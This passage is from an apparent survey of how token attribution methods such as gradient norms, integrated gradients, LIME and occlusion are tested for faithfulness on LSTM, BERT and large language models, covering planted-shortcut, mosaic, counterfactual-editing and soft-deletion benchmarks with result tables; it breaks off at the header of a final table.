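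For each task, they trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, until the errors were tiny. The last column below gives the share of the total absolute score assigned to the two numbers that matter.

| Task and method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% |
| Addition, occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.8% |
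| Subtraction, gradient-times-input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Subtraction, occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25.4% |

The gradient norm performed poorly because it gives both numbers the same score in every sequence. The gradient of $n_a - n_b$ is 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, whatever their values. Arras and colleagues did not test IG, because earlier comparisons had ranked it below other methods.

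Subtraction, unlike addition, requires the LSTM to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails on subtraction because the LSTM always had two relevant numbers during training and behaves unpredictably when one is missing. That can't be the whole explanation, because three quarters of occlusion's total score fell on the irrelevant steps, and blanking one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. Every step in the training data held a number, so an all-zero step is itself an unfamiliar input, and that alone might shift the output.

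The answer key in this test is the rule of subtraction, which the LSTM follows closely on normal sequences. Occlusion correctly measures how blanking a step changes this LSTM's output, so someone who defines importance as the effect of removal could reject the answer key. But that change is weak evidence of how the LSTM handles complete sequences.

In the same paper, occlusion performed clearly better than gradient-times-input in a deletion test on film reviews. Arras and colleagues used the bidirectional LSTM of Li and colleagues, which sorts sentences into five levels of sentiment. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and scaled the results so that random deletion is 0 and probability-based occlusion is 100.

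| Words deleted | Gradient norm | Gradient-times-input | Occlusion (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring, from correctly classified sentences | 35 | 66 | 96 |
| Lowest-scoring, from misclassified sentences | −18 | 31 | 50 |

Deleting the lowest-scoring words should remove evidence against the true class and so correct some of the model's errors. The gradient norm does worse than chance at this because its lowest-scoring words are unimportant ones such as "the".

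Occlusion has its usual advantage in the deletion test. Gradient-times-input has a similar advantage in the arithmetic test, because applying its formula to $n_a - n_b$ gives exactly the answer key. Neither test can show which method is better in general.

However, occlusion and the dot product both beat the gradient norm in Arras and colleagues' deletion test. Atanasova and colleagues found the norm well ahead of both methods on their own LSTM. Arras and colleagues scored each word for the true class, so their result is another reason to suspect that Atanasova and colleagues' test scored words for the wrong class.

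A one-cell LSTM is much simpler than any practical model. A follow-up, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), found that one variant of LRP, which had passed the arithmetic test, got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), Hao set the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so that every step of the computation was known. The LSTMs solved their tasks perfectly, but all five attribution methods that Hao tested gave wrong heatmaps. Hand-built networks give the most certainty about what the right attributions are, but a method that fails on them may still work on networks that learned from text.

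### Planting shortcuts in real datasets

Bastings and colleagues added a rule to real text data and trained standard models on it. They had in mind a debugging problem in which BERT models trained on IMDB reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "7 / 10" in the text and largely ignore the rest of the review. A developer would want an attribution method to expose such a shortcut.

They used SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. Into each they planted three kinds of shortcut, using tokens that did not occur in the original data:

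- Single token: "#0" or "#1" determines the label.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label, but only if another special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

To make a synthetic example, the researchers took a random text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. The synthetic examples increased each dataset by 20%. In the two-token shortcuts, the tokens were at most 50 tokens apart. They also inserted one of the two tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model couldn't safely rely on one token.

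Two checks show that the models learned the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, the LSTMs averaged 99.95% accuracy and the BERT models 99.91%, and none fell below 99.7%. Models trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so the other words did not help predict the labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. Bastings and colleagues also tried shortcuts that always contradicted the text's original label, with very similar results.

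The checks are less conclusive for the two-token shortcuts. Every text in those test sets contains both tokens, so a model that used only "#0" or "#1" and not the context token would also score 100%. The single tokens in the training data make this less likely, but neither check would detect it.

### Precision at k and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues report two measures. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ shortcut tokens that appear among a method's top $k$ tokens, averaged over the set $D$ of test texts:

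$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}.$$

Here $k$ is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens. The best possible mean rank is $k$.

A method that ranks the two tokens of a pair 1st and 30th has a precision of 0.5 and a rank of 30. If it ranks them 3rd and 4th, precision is 0 and the rank is 4. The second ranking is probably more useful to a developer willing to look at the top five tokens.

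### Results on the LSTM

The LSTM reads the text in both directions and has an attention layer on top. Each table cell gives precision, with the mean rank in brackets. IG uses logits and 100 steps, and LIME uses 3,000 copies masked with the unknown-word token.

| Method | SST2: single | context | ordered | IMDB: single | context | ordered | Toxicity: single | context | ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
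| Gradient, L2 norm | .95 (1) | .50 (11) | .51 (15) | 1.00 (1) | .50 (22) | .52 (50) | .37 (2) | .54 (26) | .56 (13) |
| Gradient, mean | .28 (7) | .23 (21) | .28 (20) | .25 (152) | .27 (123) | .20 (153) | .59 (6) | .48 (31) | .60 (21) |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.00 (1) | .76 (8) | .92 (3) | 1.00 (1) | .35 (212) | .81 (24) | 1.00 (1) | .68 (16) | .88 (5) |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 (1) | .72 (11) | .83 (6) | .99 (1) | .67 (118) | .80 (97) | 1.00 (1) | .95 (3) | .95 (3) |
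| IG, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 (1) | .87 (6) | .71 (12) | 1.00 (1) | .71 (112) | .79 (94) | 1.00 (1) | .71 (29) | .78 (20) |
| LIME | 1.00 (1) | .84 (6) | .85 (4) | 1.00 (1) | .66 (82) | .80 (40) | 1.00 (1) | .85 (8) | .66 (33) |
| Random | .06 (11) | .10 (16) | .10 (17) | .00 (120) | .01 (161) | .01 (162) | .03 (27) | .07 (36) | .06 (36) |

Gradient-times-input finds the token every time when the shortcut is a single token, so a test with only such shortcuts would have made the method look perfect. On the IMDB context shortcut, which has two tokens, its precision falls to .35. Its mean rank there is 212, worse than the 161 of a random order, which suggests that it often scored one of the two tokens as evidence against the prediction.

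The gradient norm has a precision of about .5 on all six two-token shortcuts, so it typically finds one token and misses the other. A faithful method would get the same result if the LSTM relied on only one of the tokens. This can't explain the result on Toxicity, where IG finds both tokens almost every time, because a token the LSTM ignored would be unlikely to rank so high by chance. The explanation remains possible on IMDB, where no method exceeds .73 on the context shortcut.

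Averaged over the nine columns, precision is .88 for IG with a zero baseline, .85 for LIME, .82 for gradient-times-input and .61 for the gradient norm. The results come from one trained model per dataset and a single run, so the small differences among the first three may not mean much. The gap between them and the gradient norm is larger and agrees with Poerner and colleagues' results on recurrent networks.

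### Results on BERT

On BERT, the gradient norm goes from the worst of the main methods to the best. The L1 and L2 norms give the same results, so they share a row.

| Method | SST2: single | context | ordered | IMDB: single | context | ordered | Toxicity: single | context | ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | .99 (1) | .99 (2) | 1.00 (2) | .99 (1) | .87 (2) | .96 (2) | .99 (1) | .99 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
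| Gradient, mean | .41 (12) | .44 (21) | .42 (21) | .41 (132) | .38 (203) | .41 (206) | .41 (48) | .45 (70) | .44 (72) |
| Gradient-times-input | .29 (17) | .58 (17) | .31 (24) | .59 (106) | .35 (214) | .50 (189) | .41 (33) | .43 (88) | .47 (69) |
| IG, zero baseline | .29 (16) | .58 (17) | .31 (24) | .59 (105) | .35 (213) | .50 (190) | .41 (33) | .43 (88) | .47 (69) |
| IG, mask baseline | .71 (2) | .58 (13) | .71 (6) | .99 (1) | .62 (110) | .61 (82) | .69 (4) | .50 (63) | .47 (40) |
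| LIME | .98 (1) | .88 (7) | .77 (5) | .99 (2) | .77 (97) | .71 (56) | 1.00 (1) | .59 (77) | .78 (21) |

The gradient norm's mean rank rounds to the best possible value in every column. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make the gradient less noisy. The gradient norm outperforms gradient-times-input here, as it does in the deletion results on RoBERTa.

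On SST2, gradient-times-input ranks the single shortcut token first in 29% of texts, yet the token's mean rank is 17, so its rank must average about 23 in the other 71%. SST2 texts have only about 20 tokens, so the shortcut token must have been last or nearly last in most of those texts. On IMDB, where reviews are roughly ten times as long, the figures imply an average rank of about 257 when the method misses.

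Gradient-times-input thus seems to detect that the token matters but often gives it the wrong sign. In Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's tests on RoBERTa, the method also did much better when they ignored the signs. Layer normalization could cause this, because it removes most of each token's score and the small remainder can have either sign. Ranking by absolute value might have improved the results, but Bastings and colleagues did not try it on BERT.

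Layer normalization can also explain why IG with a zero baseline gives the same precision as gradient-times-input in all nine columns. Suppose the path from the baseline shrinks the whole vector that enters BERT's first normalization, which leaves the output unchanged until the vector is almost zero. At a fraction $t$ of the way from zero to the input, the gradient is then $1/t$ times the gradient at the input. With $m$ steps,

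$$s_i = (x_i \cdot g_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k} = (x_i \cdot g_i)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m\right).$$

Every token's score is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking can't change, however many steps IG takes. If this happened, IG did poorly with a zero baseline because of where the researchers applied it in the network. Madsen and colleagues found that zero-baseline IG behaved quite differently from gradient-times-input on RoBERTa, perhaps because they changed only the word embedding and left the position vector in place.

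### The effect of settings

Taking the mean of the gradient instead of its norm cuts the average precision on BERT from .98 to .42. Bastings and colleagues blame the mean for the poor results of Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), whose gradient and IG scores found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time. Using the L1 or L2 norm rarely makes much difference. The largest gap is on the LSTM's single-token Toxicity shortcut, where L1 has a precision of .29 and L2 has .37.

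Switching from the logit to the probability matters only for IG, as expected for models with a single logit. These are IG's average precisions over the nine BERT results:

| IG baseline | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | .44 | .44 |
| Mask token | .65 | .43 |
| Padding token | .36 | .27 |

The zero baseline is the exception, which is expected if the model's output stays the same along the path. The choices matter less on the LSTM, where the averages for the zero and unknown-word baselines lie between .80 and .88.

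Running IG with 1,000 steps instead of 100 makes almost no difference. The exceptions are two context shortcuts on BERT with the mask baseline and probabilities as the output, where precision rises from .37 to .48 on SST2 and from .34 to .47 on IMDB. Even the best version of IG on BERT is far behind the gradient norm, so a user gains more from checking the baseline and the output than from adding steps.

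LIME needs enough masked copies of the input to be precise. On BERT's single-token Toxicity shortcut, going from 100 copies to 1,000 raises precision from .67 to .98, while going to 3,000 adds only .02. In most cases, LIME also works better when it replaces words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token (.88 against .62 on the SST2 context shortcut). Bastings and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning still exposes BERT to the unknown-word token but not to the mask token. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar trained their models on masked text for the same reason.

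### Mosaics of sentences

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, May 2024) also used spliced texts, but with transformers. It used three DistilBERT models trained on SST-2, IMDB and Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with six emotions. Each text is a "mosaic" in which half of the sentences or reviews belong to a target class and half to other classes. The mosaics have four parts for SST-2 and Emotion, but two for IMDB because DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. The model classified each part correctly on its own, which makes it more likely that each part contains evidence the model can use.

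Poerner and colleagues checked only the top word, but TextFocus uses every score. Positive scores should fall in the target-class parts and negative scores in the others. The measure divides the scores in each part by that part's length, then computes the share of the total absolute score that has the right sign for its place. If the target parts have scores of +0.6 and −0.1 after this division, and the other parts have +0.1 and −0.2, the result is 0.8. (The published formula leaves out the absolute values, but the measure makes sense only with them.) A method that assigns scores at random gets about 0.5.

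| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, unknown-word baseline | .918 | .830 | .943 |
| LIME | .902 | .852 | .845 |
| Gradient (mean), gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT, gradient SHAP | about .5 | about .5 | about .5 |

Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the baseline and slightly altered copies of the input. Mariotti and colleagues rate IG the best of the six methods when they also consider computing time. IG leads LIME by .016 on SST-2 and .098 on Emotion but trails it by .022 on IMDB, so IG's overall advantage in faithfulness comes mostly from the Emotion tweets.

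IG did well with all five special tokens tested as baselines. Steps were added until the attribution scores summed to within 1% of the correct total. Replacing the trained SST-2 model with one that had random weights lowered IG's average from .91 to .51, so the result depends on what the model learned.

Mariotti and colleagues took the gradient's mean over the embedding dimensions because their measure needs negative scores, so the gradient's poor score is not evidence about the gradient norm. A norm's score would be only the share of its total that falls in the target parts. If the model gives equal weight to the evidence for each class, that share would be about half, even if the norm identified exactly the right words in every sentence.

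The result for gradient-times-input agrees with its failure on BERT. The results for IG are harder to compare because TextFocus required IG only to assign the right sign to the right half of the text, while Bastings and colleagues required it to find one or two tokens among up to several hundred. They also did not test the unknown-word baseline on BERT.

### Artificial tokens and ordinary words

Spliced texts use ordinary words, but a sentence's label doesn't prove that the model used that sentence. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that a positive review can contain criticism, and that a mislabelled sentence may hold no evidence for its labelled class. They compared mosaics of correctly classified tweets with mosaics of misclassified tweets, and scores were lower and more variable on the misclassified set. A low score can therefore reflect an error in the answer key rather than in the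 attribution.

The correct answer is more certain with planted shortcuts, but they are unlike most of what a classifier learns. "#0" always determines the label, has no other meaning and outweighs every other word. In ordinary sentiment analysis, a model combines many weak clues, some of which contradict each other. A method that reliably finds one dominant token may still rank those weak clues badly.

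Using new tokens could also give the gradient norm an advantage on BERT. Because of layer normalization, the gradient norm tends to rank tokens with small vectors higher, even if the model makes little use of them. Tokens added to the vocabulary just before fine-tuning have had little training, and their embeddings may differ in size from those of ordinary words. Inserting new tokens that have no connection with the label would test for this effect, since a faithful method should rank them low. The effect can't explain the gradient norm's lead over gradient-times-input on RoBERTa, because those deletion tests used ordinary text.

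What a model learned before fine-tuning can also complicate these tests. *GECOBench* (2024) tests attributions for BERT on sentences in which the researchers control the gendered words, so the words that should matter are known. Gender biases from BERT's original training affected the attributions, and retraining different layers improved the scores. A method's score therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the model learned the intended rule.

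## Tests on language models

A classifier chooses among a few labels, while a language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so a single score per word may mix several explanations. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) gives the example of a model that continues "At the polling station people" with "vote". The word "people" explains why the verb is plural, and "polling station" explains why it is "vote" and not "sing". Whether a method should rank "people" first therefore depends on which choice we want explained.

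One way to narrow the question is to compare the predicted token $y_t$ with one alternative $y_f$, called the foil:

$$s_i^{C} = s_i(y_t) - s_i(y_f).$$

With "vote" as the target and "votes" as the foil, evidence for the meaning should largely cancel, leaving evidence for the plural. Subtracting the scores gives the same result as attributing the difference between the two outputs for gradient-times-input and IG, but not for the gradient norm. If the gradients for target and foil are (3, 1) and (1, 3), subtracting their norms gives 0, but the gradient of the difference is (2, −2), which has a norm of about 2.8. Researchers who want a contrastive norm therefore have to subtract the gradients before taking the norm.

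Each token in a generated answer is also a separate output, with its own set of scores over the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of 200 tokens needs 200 sets, so IG with 20 steps takes 4,000 forward and backward passes. Someone who wants one highlighted prompt for the whole answer must combine the sets, usually by adding them.

### Agreement in LSTM, QRNN and transformer models

Ding and Koehn trained three language models on Wikipedia text: an LSTM with 162 million parameters, a QRNN (a recurrent network that uses convolutions for part of its computation) with 154 million, and a transformer with 247 million. All three are very small by current standards. To isolate one distinction, the researchers replaced each model's last layer with a small classifier that predicts only whether the next verb is singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine.

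Their main test resembles Poerner and colleagues' test of verb agreement. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the verb should be singular, so "consultant" is a cue and "parents" is a distractor. A method passes if it scores at least one cue above every distractor. If the model predicts the wrong number, a distractor should score highest instead. The verb data are 1,448 news sentences and 6,280 template sentences, and the pronoun data are 586 document passages and 1,000 template sentences.

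Ding and Koehn's "vanilla gradient" is gradient-times-input, because they take the dot product of the gradient with the embedding. They also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added (here 30), and IG with 100 steps. An appendix gives results for the gradient norm. The table shows the share of cases in which each method passed, and a random ranking passes about half the time.

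| Model | Method | Verbs: news | Verbs: templates | Pronouns: documents | Pronouns: templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient-times-input | .45 | .30 | .29 | .40 |
| | Gradient norm | .68 | .64 | .46 | .68 |
| | SmoothGrad | .78 | .95 | .80 | .98 |
| | IG | .82 | .89 | .59 | .88 |
| QRNN | Gradient-times-input | .46 | .51 | .67 | .24 |
| | Gradient norm | .63 | .58 | .43 | .53 |
| | SmoothGrad | .58 | .71 | .50 | .79 |
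| | IG | .70 | .80 | .74 | .77 |
| Transformer | Gradient-times-input | .55 | .72 | .67 | .78 |
| | Gradient norm | .60 | .67 | .51 | .48 |
| | SmoothGrad | .84 | .90 | .96 | .99 |
| | IG | .73 | .85 | .83 | .81 |

IG outperforms gradient-times-input in all twelve comparisons. Whether it outperforms SmoothGrad depends on the architecture. SmoothGrad does better on all four datasets with the transformer and on three with the LSTM, but IG does better on three with the QRNN.

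Gradient-times-input does worse than chance on the LSTM in every column, although Poerner and colleagues found it reasonably good at verb agreement on a smaller LSTM. Ding and Koehn warn that results from small models don't automatically carry over to large ones. The difference between these two results is a clear example, though the tests also differ in detail.

Whether gradient norm or gradient-times-input does better also depends on the architecture. The norm does better in seven of the eight comparisons on recurrent models, and gradient-times-input in three of the four on the transformer. Bastings and colleagues found the reverse with planted shortcuts, where gradient-times-input was better on the LSTM and the norm on BERT. As in Poerner and colleagues' tests, the norm is at a disadvantage because it has no sign to separate cues from distractors. Ding and Koehn dropped the norm from their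 main results partly for this reason.

They class this as a test of plausibility, because it uses grammar to determine which noun should matter. The models don't always follow grammar. In one sentence, a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods in the main comparison pointed to a singular noun that was not the subject. The methods may have correctly identified the noun the model relied on, even though the test counts that noun as wrong.

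### Consistency as a measure of faithfulness

Ding and Koehn measured faithfulness by checking whether attribution scores stay the same after input changes that shouldn't affect the model's reasoning. One test replaces nouns with others of the same gender or number, such as "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy", then correlates the scores before and after.

| Model | Gradient-times-input | SmoothGrad | IG |
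|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | .45 to .53 | .40 to .56 | .70 to .80 |
| QRNN | .22 to .57 | .17 to .24 | .39 to .62 |
| Transformer | .37 to .55 | .60 to .78 | .48 to .54 |

IG is the most consistent method on the LSTM, and SmoothGrad is the most consistent on the transformer. On the LSTM, however, SmoothGrad passed the agreement test more often than IG, so which of the two is better on that model depends on the kind of test.

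The other test compares a model with a smaller copy trained to imitate it. Correlations were lower throughout. On the transformer, whose copy had 4 layers instead of 16, SmoothGrad reached .57 to .69, IG .22 to .45 and gradient-times-input .10 to .29. Two models can give similar answers for different reasons, so even faithful attributions may correlate weakly. For the QRNN, whose copy had only one fewer layer, IG's pass rate on the verb templates rose from .80 to .98.

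High consistency isn't enough to show that a method is faithful. A method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly consistent but reveal nothing about the model. Ding and Koehn recommend trusting a method only if it does well on both agreement and consistency, and testing it on the exact model being explained.

### Replacing tokens with plausible text

Deletion tests are harder to justify for models that write text from left to right, because most of them, unlike BERT, were not trained with mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured the problem on Gemma-2b, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. They counted an altered SST-2 sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences.

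For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, replacing the words that had the largest gradient norms with unknown-word tokens made 97.5% of sentences out-of-distribution. Replacing them with mask tokens did so for 94.8%, and deleting them did so for 19.9%. For versions fine-tuned on the task, no kind of replacement made more than 2.3% of sentences out-of-distribution. A deletion test may therefore be reasonable for a fine-tuned classifier but misleading for a general-purpose, instruction-tuned model.

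Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid the problem by having a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps with fluent text. They train the editor on sentences with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, each accompanied by its label, so that it learns to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. The test then works as follows:

1. Gemma predicts a label for a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens.
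2. The researchers mask the top 10% and tell the editor to write replacements that fit the runner-up label.
3. If Gemma's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method counts as more faithful if the editor needs fewer masked tokens to change the prediction. These are the average percentages of tokens masked for fine-tuned Gemma on 200 texts per dataset, averaged here over three editors with 1.4 to 6 billion parameters. AG-News consists of news stories in four categories.

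| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 |
| Occlusion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 |
| Gradient-times-input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 |
| IG, 5 steps | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 |

The gradient norm does best on both film-review datasets, beating gradient-times-input by 6 to 8 points, and the L2 norm gives nearly the same results. The order is the same with all three editors. On AG-News, every method is within about two points of random. The averages there are so close to the 50% limit that many predictions must have stayed the same even after the heaviest editing, which hides most differences between methods.

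Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's setup probably explains some of IG's failure. They used five steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary. They also computed IG separately for the target and the foil, divided each set of scores by its norm, and then subtracted. If the target's scores are (2, 1) and the foil's are (1, 0.5), the plain difference is (1, 0.5), but after this division the two sets are identical and the difference is zero. They treated KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME that estimates Shapley values, in the same way, and it also did no better than random, whereas all the methods without this division clearly beat random on the film reviews.

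The test may favor the gradient norm because it measures where an edit can most easily change the prediction, which is close to what the norm estimates. A word that already counts against the predicted label can be a good place to edit, and only an unsigned method would rank it near the top. However, occlusion did almost as well as the norm, even though it measures the effect of removing a word.

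Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that the simpler methods were generally less effective with the instruction-tuned Gemma, which classified the texts without task training. They also report that rankings stay consistent across editors but differ greatly under other kinds of replacement.

### ReAGent and soft deletion

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) uses fluent replacements to compute the importance scores themselves. The method starts with random scores and repeatedly replaces 30% of the prompt with words suggested by RoBERTa. If the predicted token becomes less likely, the replaced tokens' scores rise and the other tokens' scores fall. The method stops when the model still ranks the predicted token in its top three after the lowest-scoring 70% of the prompt is replaced.

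Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven methods on six GPT and OPT models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The baselines included gradient-times-input and IG from a zero baseline, but not the gradient norm or plain occlusion. They used three kinds of prompt, averaging only 35 to 50 tokens: 200 stories with a "why" question, 238 openings of Wikipedia biographies, and 37 to 149 passages that lead towards a particular word. They report that ReAGent was consistently the most faithful method. However, ReAGent's stopping rule is a kind of sufficiency test, so it should do well when the evaluation measures sufficiency.

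They evaluated the methods with soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The ordinary versions remove or keep the few highest-scoring tokens, while the soft versions use every token's score as a probability. The soft sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$, the token's score, and otherwise replaces it with a zero vector. The soft comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$. A token with a score of 0.9 is therefore usually kept in the first test and zeroed in the second.

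The tests then compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using the Hellinger distance. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\big)^2},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when important tokens tend to stay, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go. Then

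$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Higher is better for both, unlike in ERASER, where lower sufficiency is better.

### The number of words kept

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, found a flaw in these scores. The expected number of surviving words is the sum of the attribution scores, so a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text and gets better sufficiency even if its ranking is poor. They demonstrated this on IMDB reviews with Llama:

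| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient-times-input | 19 | 0.086 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat all three gradient methods because they kept about four times as many words. Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, combines gradients with attention weights. It also kept many more words than the gradient methods.

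Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average survival probability equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, the scores 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.4. To raise the average to a target of 0.6, we set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.4 and keeps the tokens in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with three random samples each time, and report the area under the resulting curve.

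The corrected test still depends on more than the ranking. Two methods that rank the tokens identically can get different results if one gives most of the weight to a single token and the other spreads it out. Researchers also have to convert signed scores to numbers between 0 and 1 to use them as probabilities, and the conversion method can affect the result.

### Results on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used 2,000 texts each from IMDB and SST2, the yes/no questions of BoolQ, and the "why" questions and biographies that Zhao and Shan had used. For the last two, which require longer answers, they evaluated every fifth generated token. They ran IG with 16 steps.

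On Llama, the corrected sufficiency averages 0.504 for gradient-times-input, 0.504 for IG and 0.500 for the gradient norm, compared with 0.427 for random scores. All three methods find useful words, but this test can't distinguish between them. On Mistral, comprehensiveness averages 0.493 for gradient-times-input, 0.499 for IG, 0.490 for the gradient norm and 0.499 for random scores, so none of the three methods beats chance.

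These results are sensitive to experimental details. In an earlier version of the paper, which already used the correction, random scores came out ahead of all three gradient methods on Llama, with a sufficiency of 0.379 against 0.329 to 0.339. They also led in comprehensiveness on Mistral, with 0.548 against at most 0.405 for the gradient methods.

Zeroing embeddings can also change a transformer's attention weights, which might affect the output more than the missing words do. To control for this, Huang and Chan recorded the attention weights on the intact text and reused them for the altered text. They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three classification datasets, removing or restoring 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the prediction differed from the original. The table gives averages over datasets and includes a test on the 70-billion-parameter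 Llama.

| Test | Model | Gradient norm | Gradient-times-input | IG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Llama 70B | .603 | .595 | .601 | .510 |
| Comprehensiveness | Llama 70B | .385 | .372 | .366 | .377 |
| Sufficiency, fixed attention | Llama 8B | .575 | .582 | .571 | .482 |
| Comprehensiveness, fixed attention | Llama 8B | .516 | .523 | .511 | .466 |
| Sufficiency, fixed attention | Mistral 7B | .553 | .551 | .541 | .476 |
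| Comprehensiveness, fixed attention | Mistral 7B | .644 | .611 | .601 | .602 |
| Deletion | Llama 8B | .246 | .265 | .245 | .231 |
| Deletion | Mistral 7B | .259 | .260 | .252 | .238 |
| Insertion (lower is better) | Llama 8B | .152 | .144 | .153 | .213 |
| Insertion (lower is better) | Mistral 7B | .140 | .143 | .152 | .224 |

The gradient methods clearly beat random scores when a test keeps or restores the words they score highest, but much less clearly when it removes those words. One reason may be that texts contain redundant clues. Another is that removing random words also damages a sentence.

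The small advantage in the deletion test comes mostly from BoolQ. On Llama and the two film-review datasets, the gradient norm and IG both did slightly worse than random. On IMDB, for example, they scored .168 and .169, compared with .177 for random.

SST2 also distorts the Mistral averages with fixed attention. Random scores reached a comprehensiveness of 1.03 on that dataset, meaning that partly zeroed sentences changed the prediction more than fully zeroed ones. Without SST2, random scores average about .49, IG .56, and gradient-times-input and the gradient norm .58 each. The gradient norm's apparent lead over gradient-times-input therefore comes from SST2 alone.

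The same experiments are an independent test of ReAGent. In the deletion test, it scored .237 on Llama, barely above the random baseline's .231, and on Mistral it scored slightly below random. It also took 17.5 seconds per IMDB review on Llama, compared with 0.6 seconds for gradient-times-input and 6.5 for IG. Either the original result doesn't extend to these models and longer texts, or it depended on the test that Zhao and Shan used.

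Grad-ELLM's results need similar caution. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it uses by picking the one that scored best on the corrected measures. They did not tune the older methods this way.

### Following influence through generated text

All of these tests explain one next-token prediction at a time, even when the model writes a long answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that adding up the prompt scores across output tokens misses indirect influence. If a model works out an intermediate result and then uses it, the prompt sentence that led to that result may have no direct effect on the final answer.

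They first set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. Then they add up the influence along every path back to the prompt. Suppose the first generated token depends 0.9 on prompt word A and 0.1 on prompt word B, and the second depends 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on the first generated token. B has more direct influence than A on the second token, but including the indirect path reverses the order, with $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$ for A and $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$ for B. If $W$ is the matrix of direct weights, then $W(I - W)^{-1}$ gives the total influence along all paths.

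Walker and Ewetz applied this to five scoring methods on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. It improved the deletion results in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average, depending on the set of experiments. How scores are combined over generation steps can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

The baseline rows, which simply add up direct influence, compare IG with occlusion of whole sentences. For IG, the researchers used 20 steps from the embedding of the end-of-text token and averaged the token scores within each sentence. For occlusion, they replaced a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measured the fall in the log-probability of the answer. There were no rows for the gradient norm or gradient-times-input.

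Walker and Ewetz tested the methods on a dataset of arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They measured coverage, which is the share of the real sentences that get between half and one and a half times an equal share of the total score. They also ran a deletion test, which replaces sentences with end-of-text tokens in order of their scores and measures the area under the curve of the answer's probability. A lower area is better.

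| Model | Coverage: IG | Coverage: occlusion | Deletion: IG | Deletion: occlusion |
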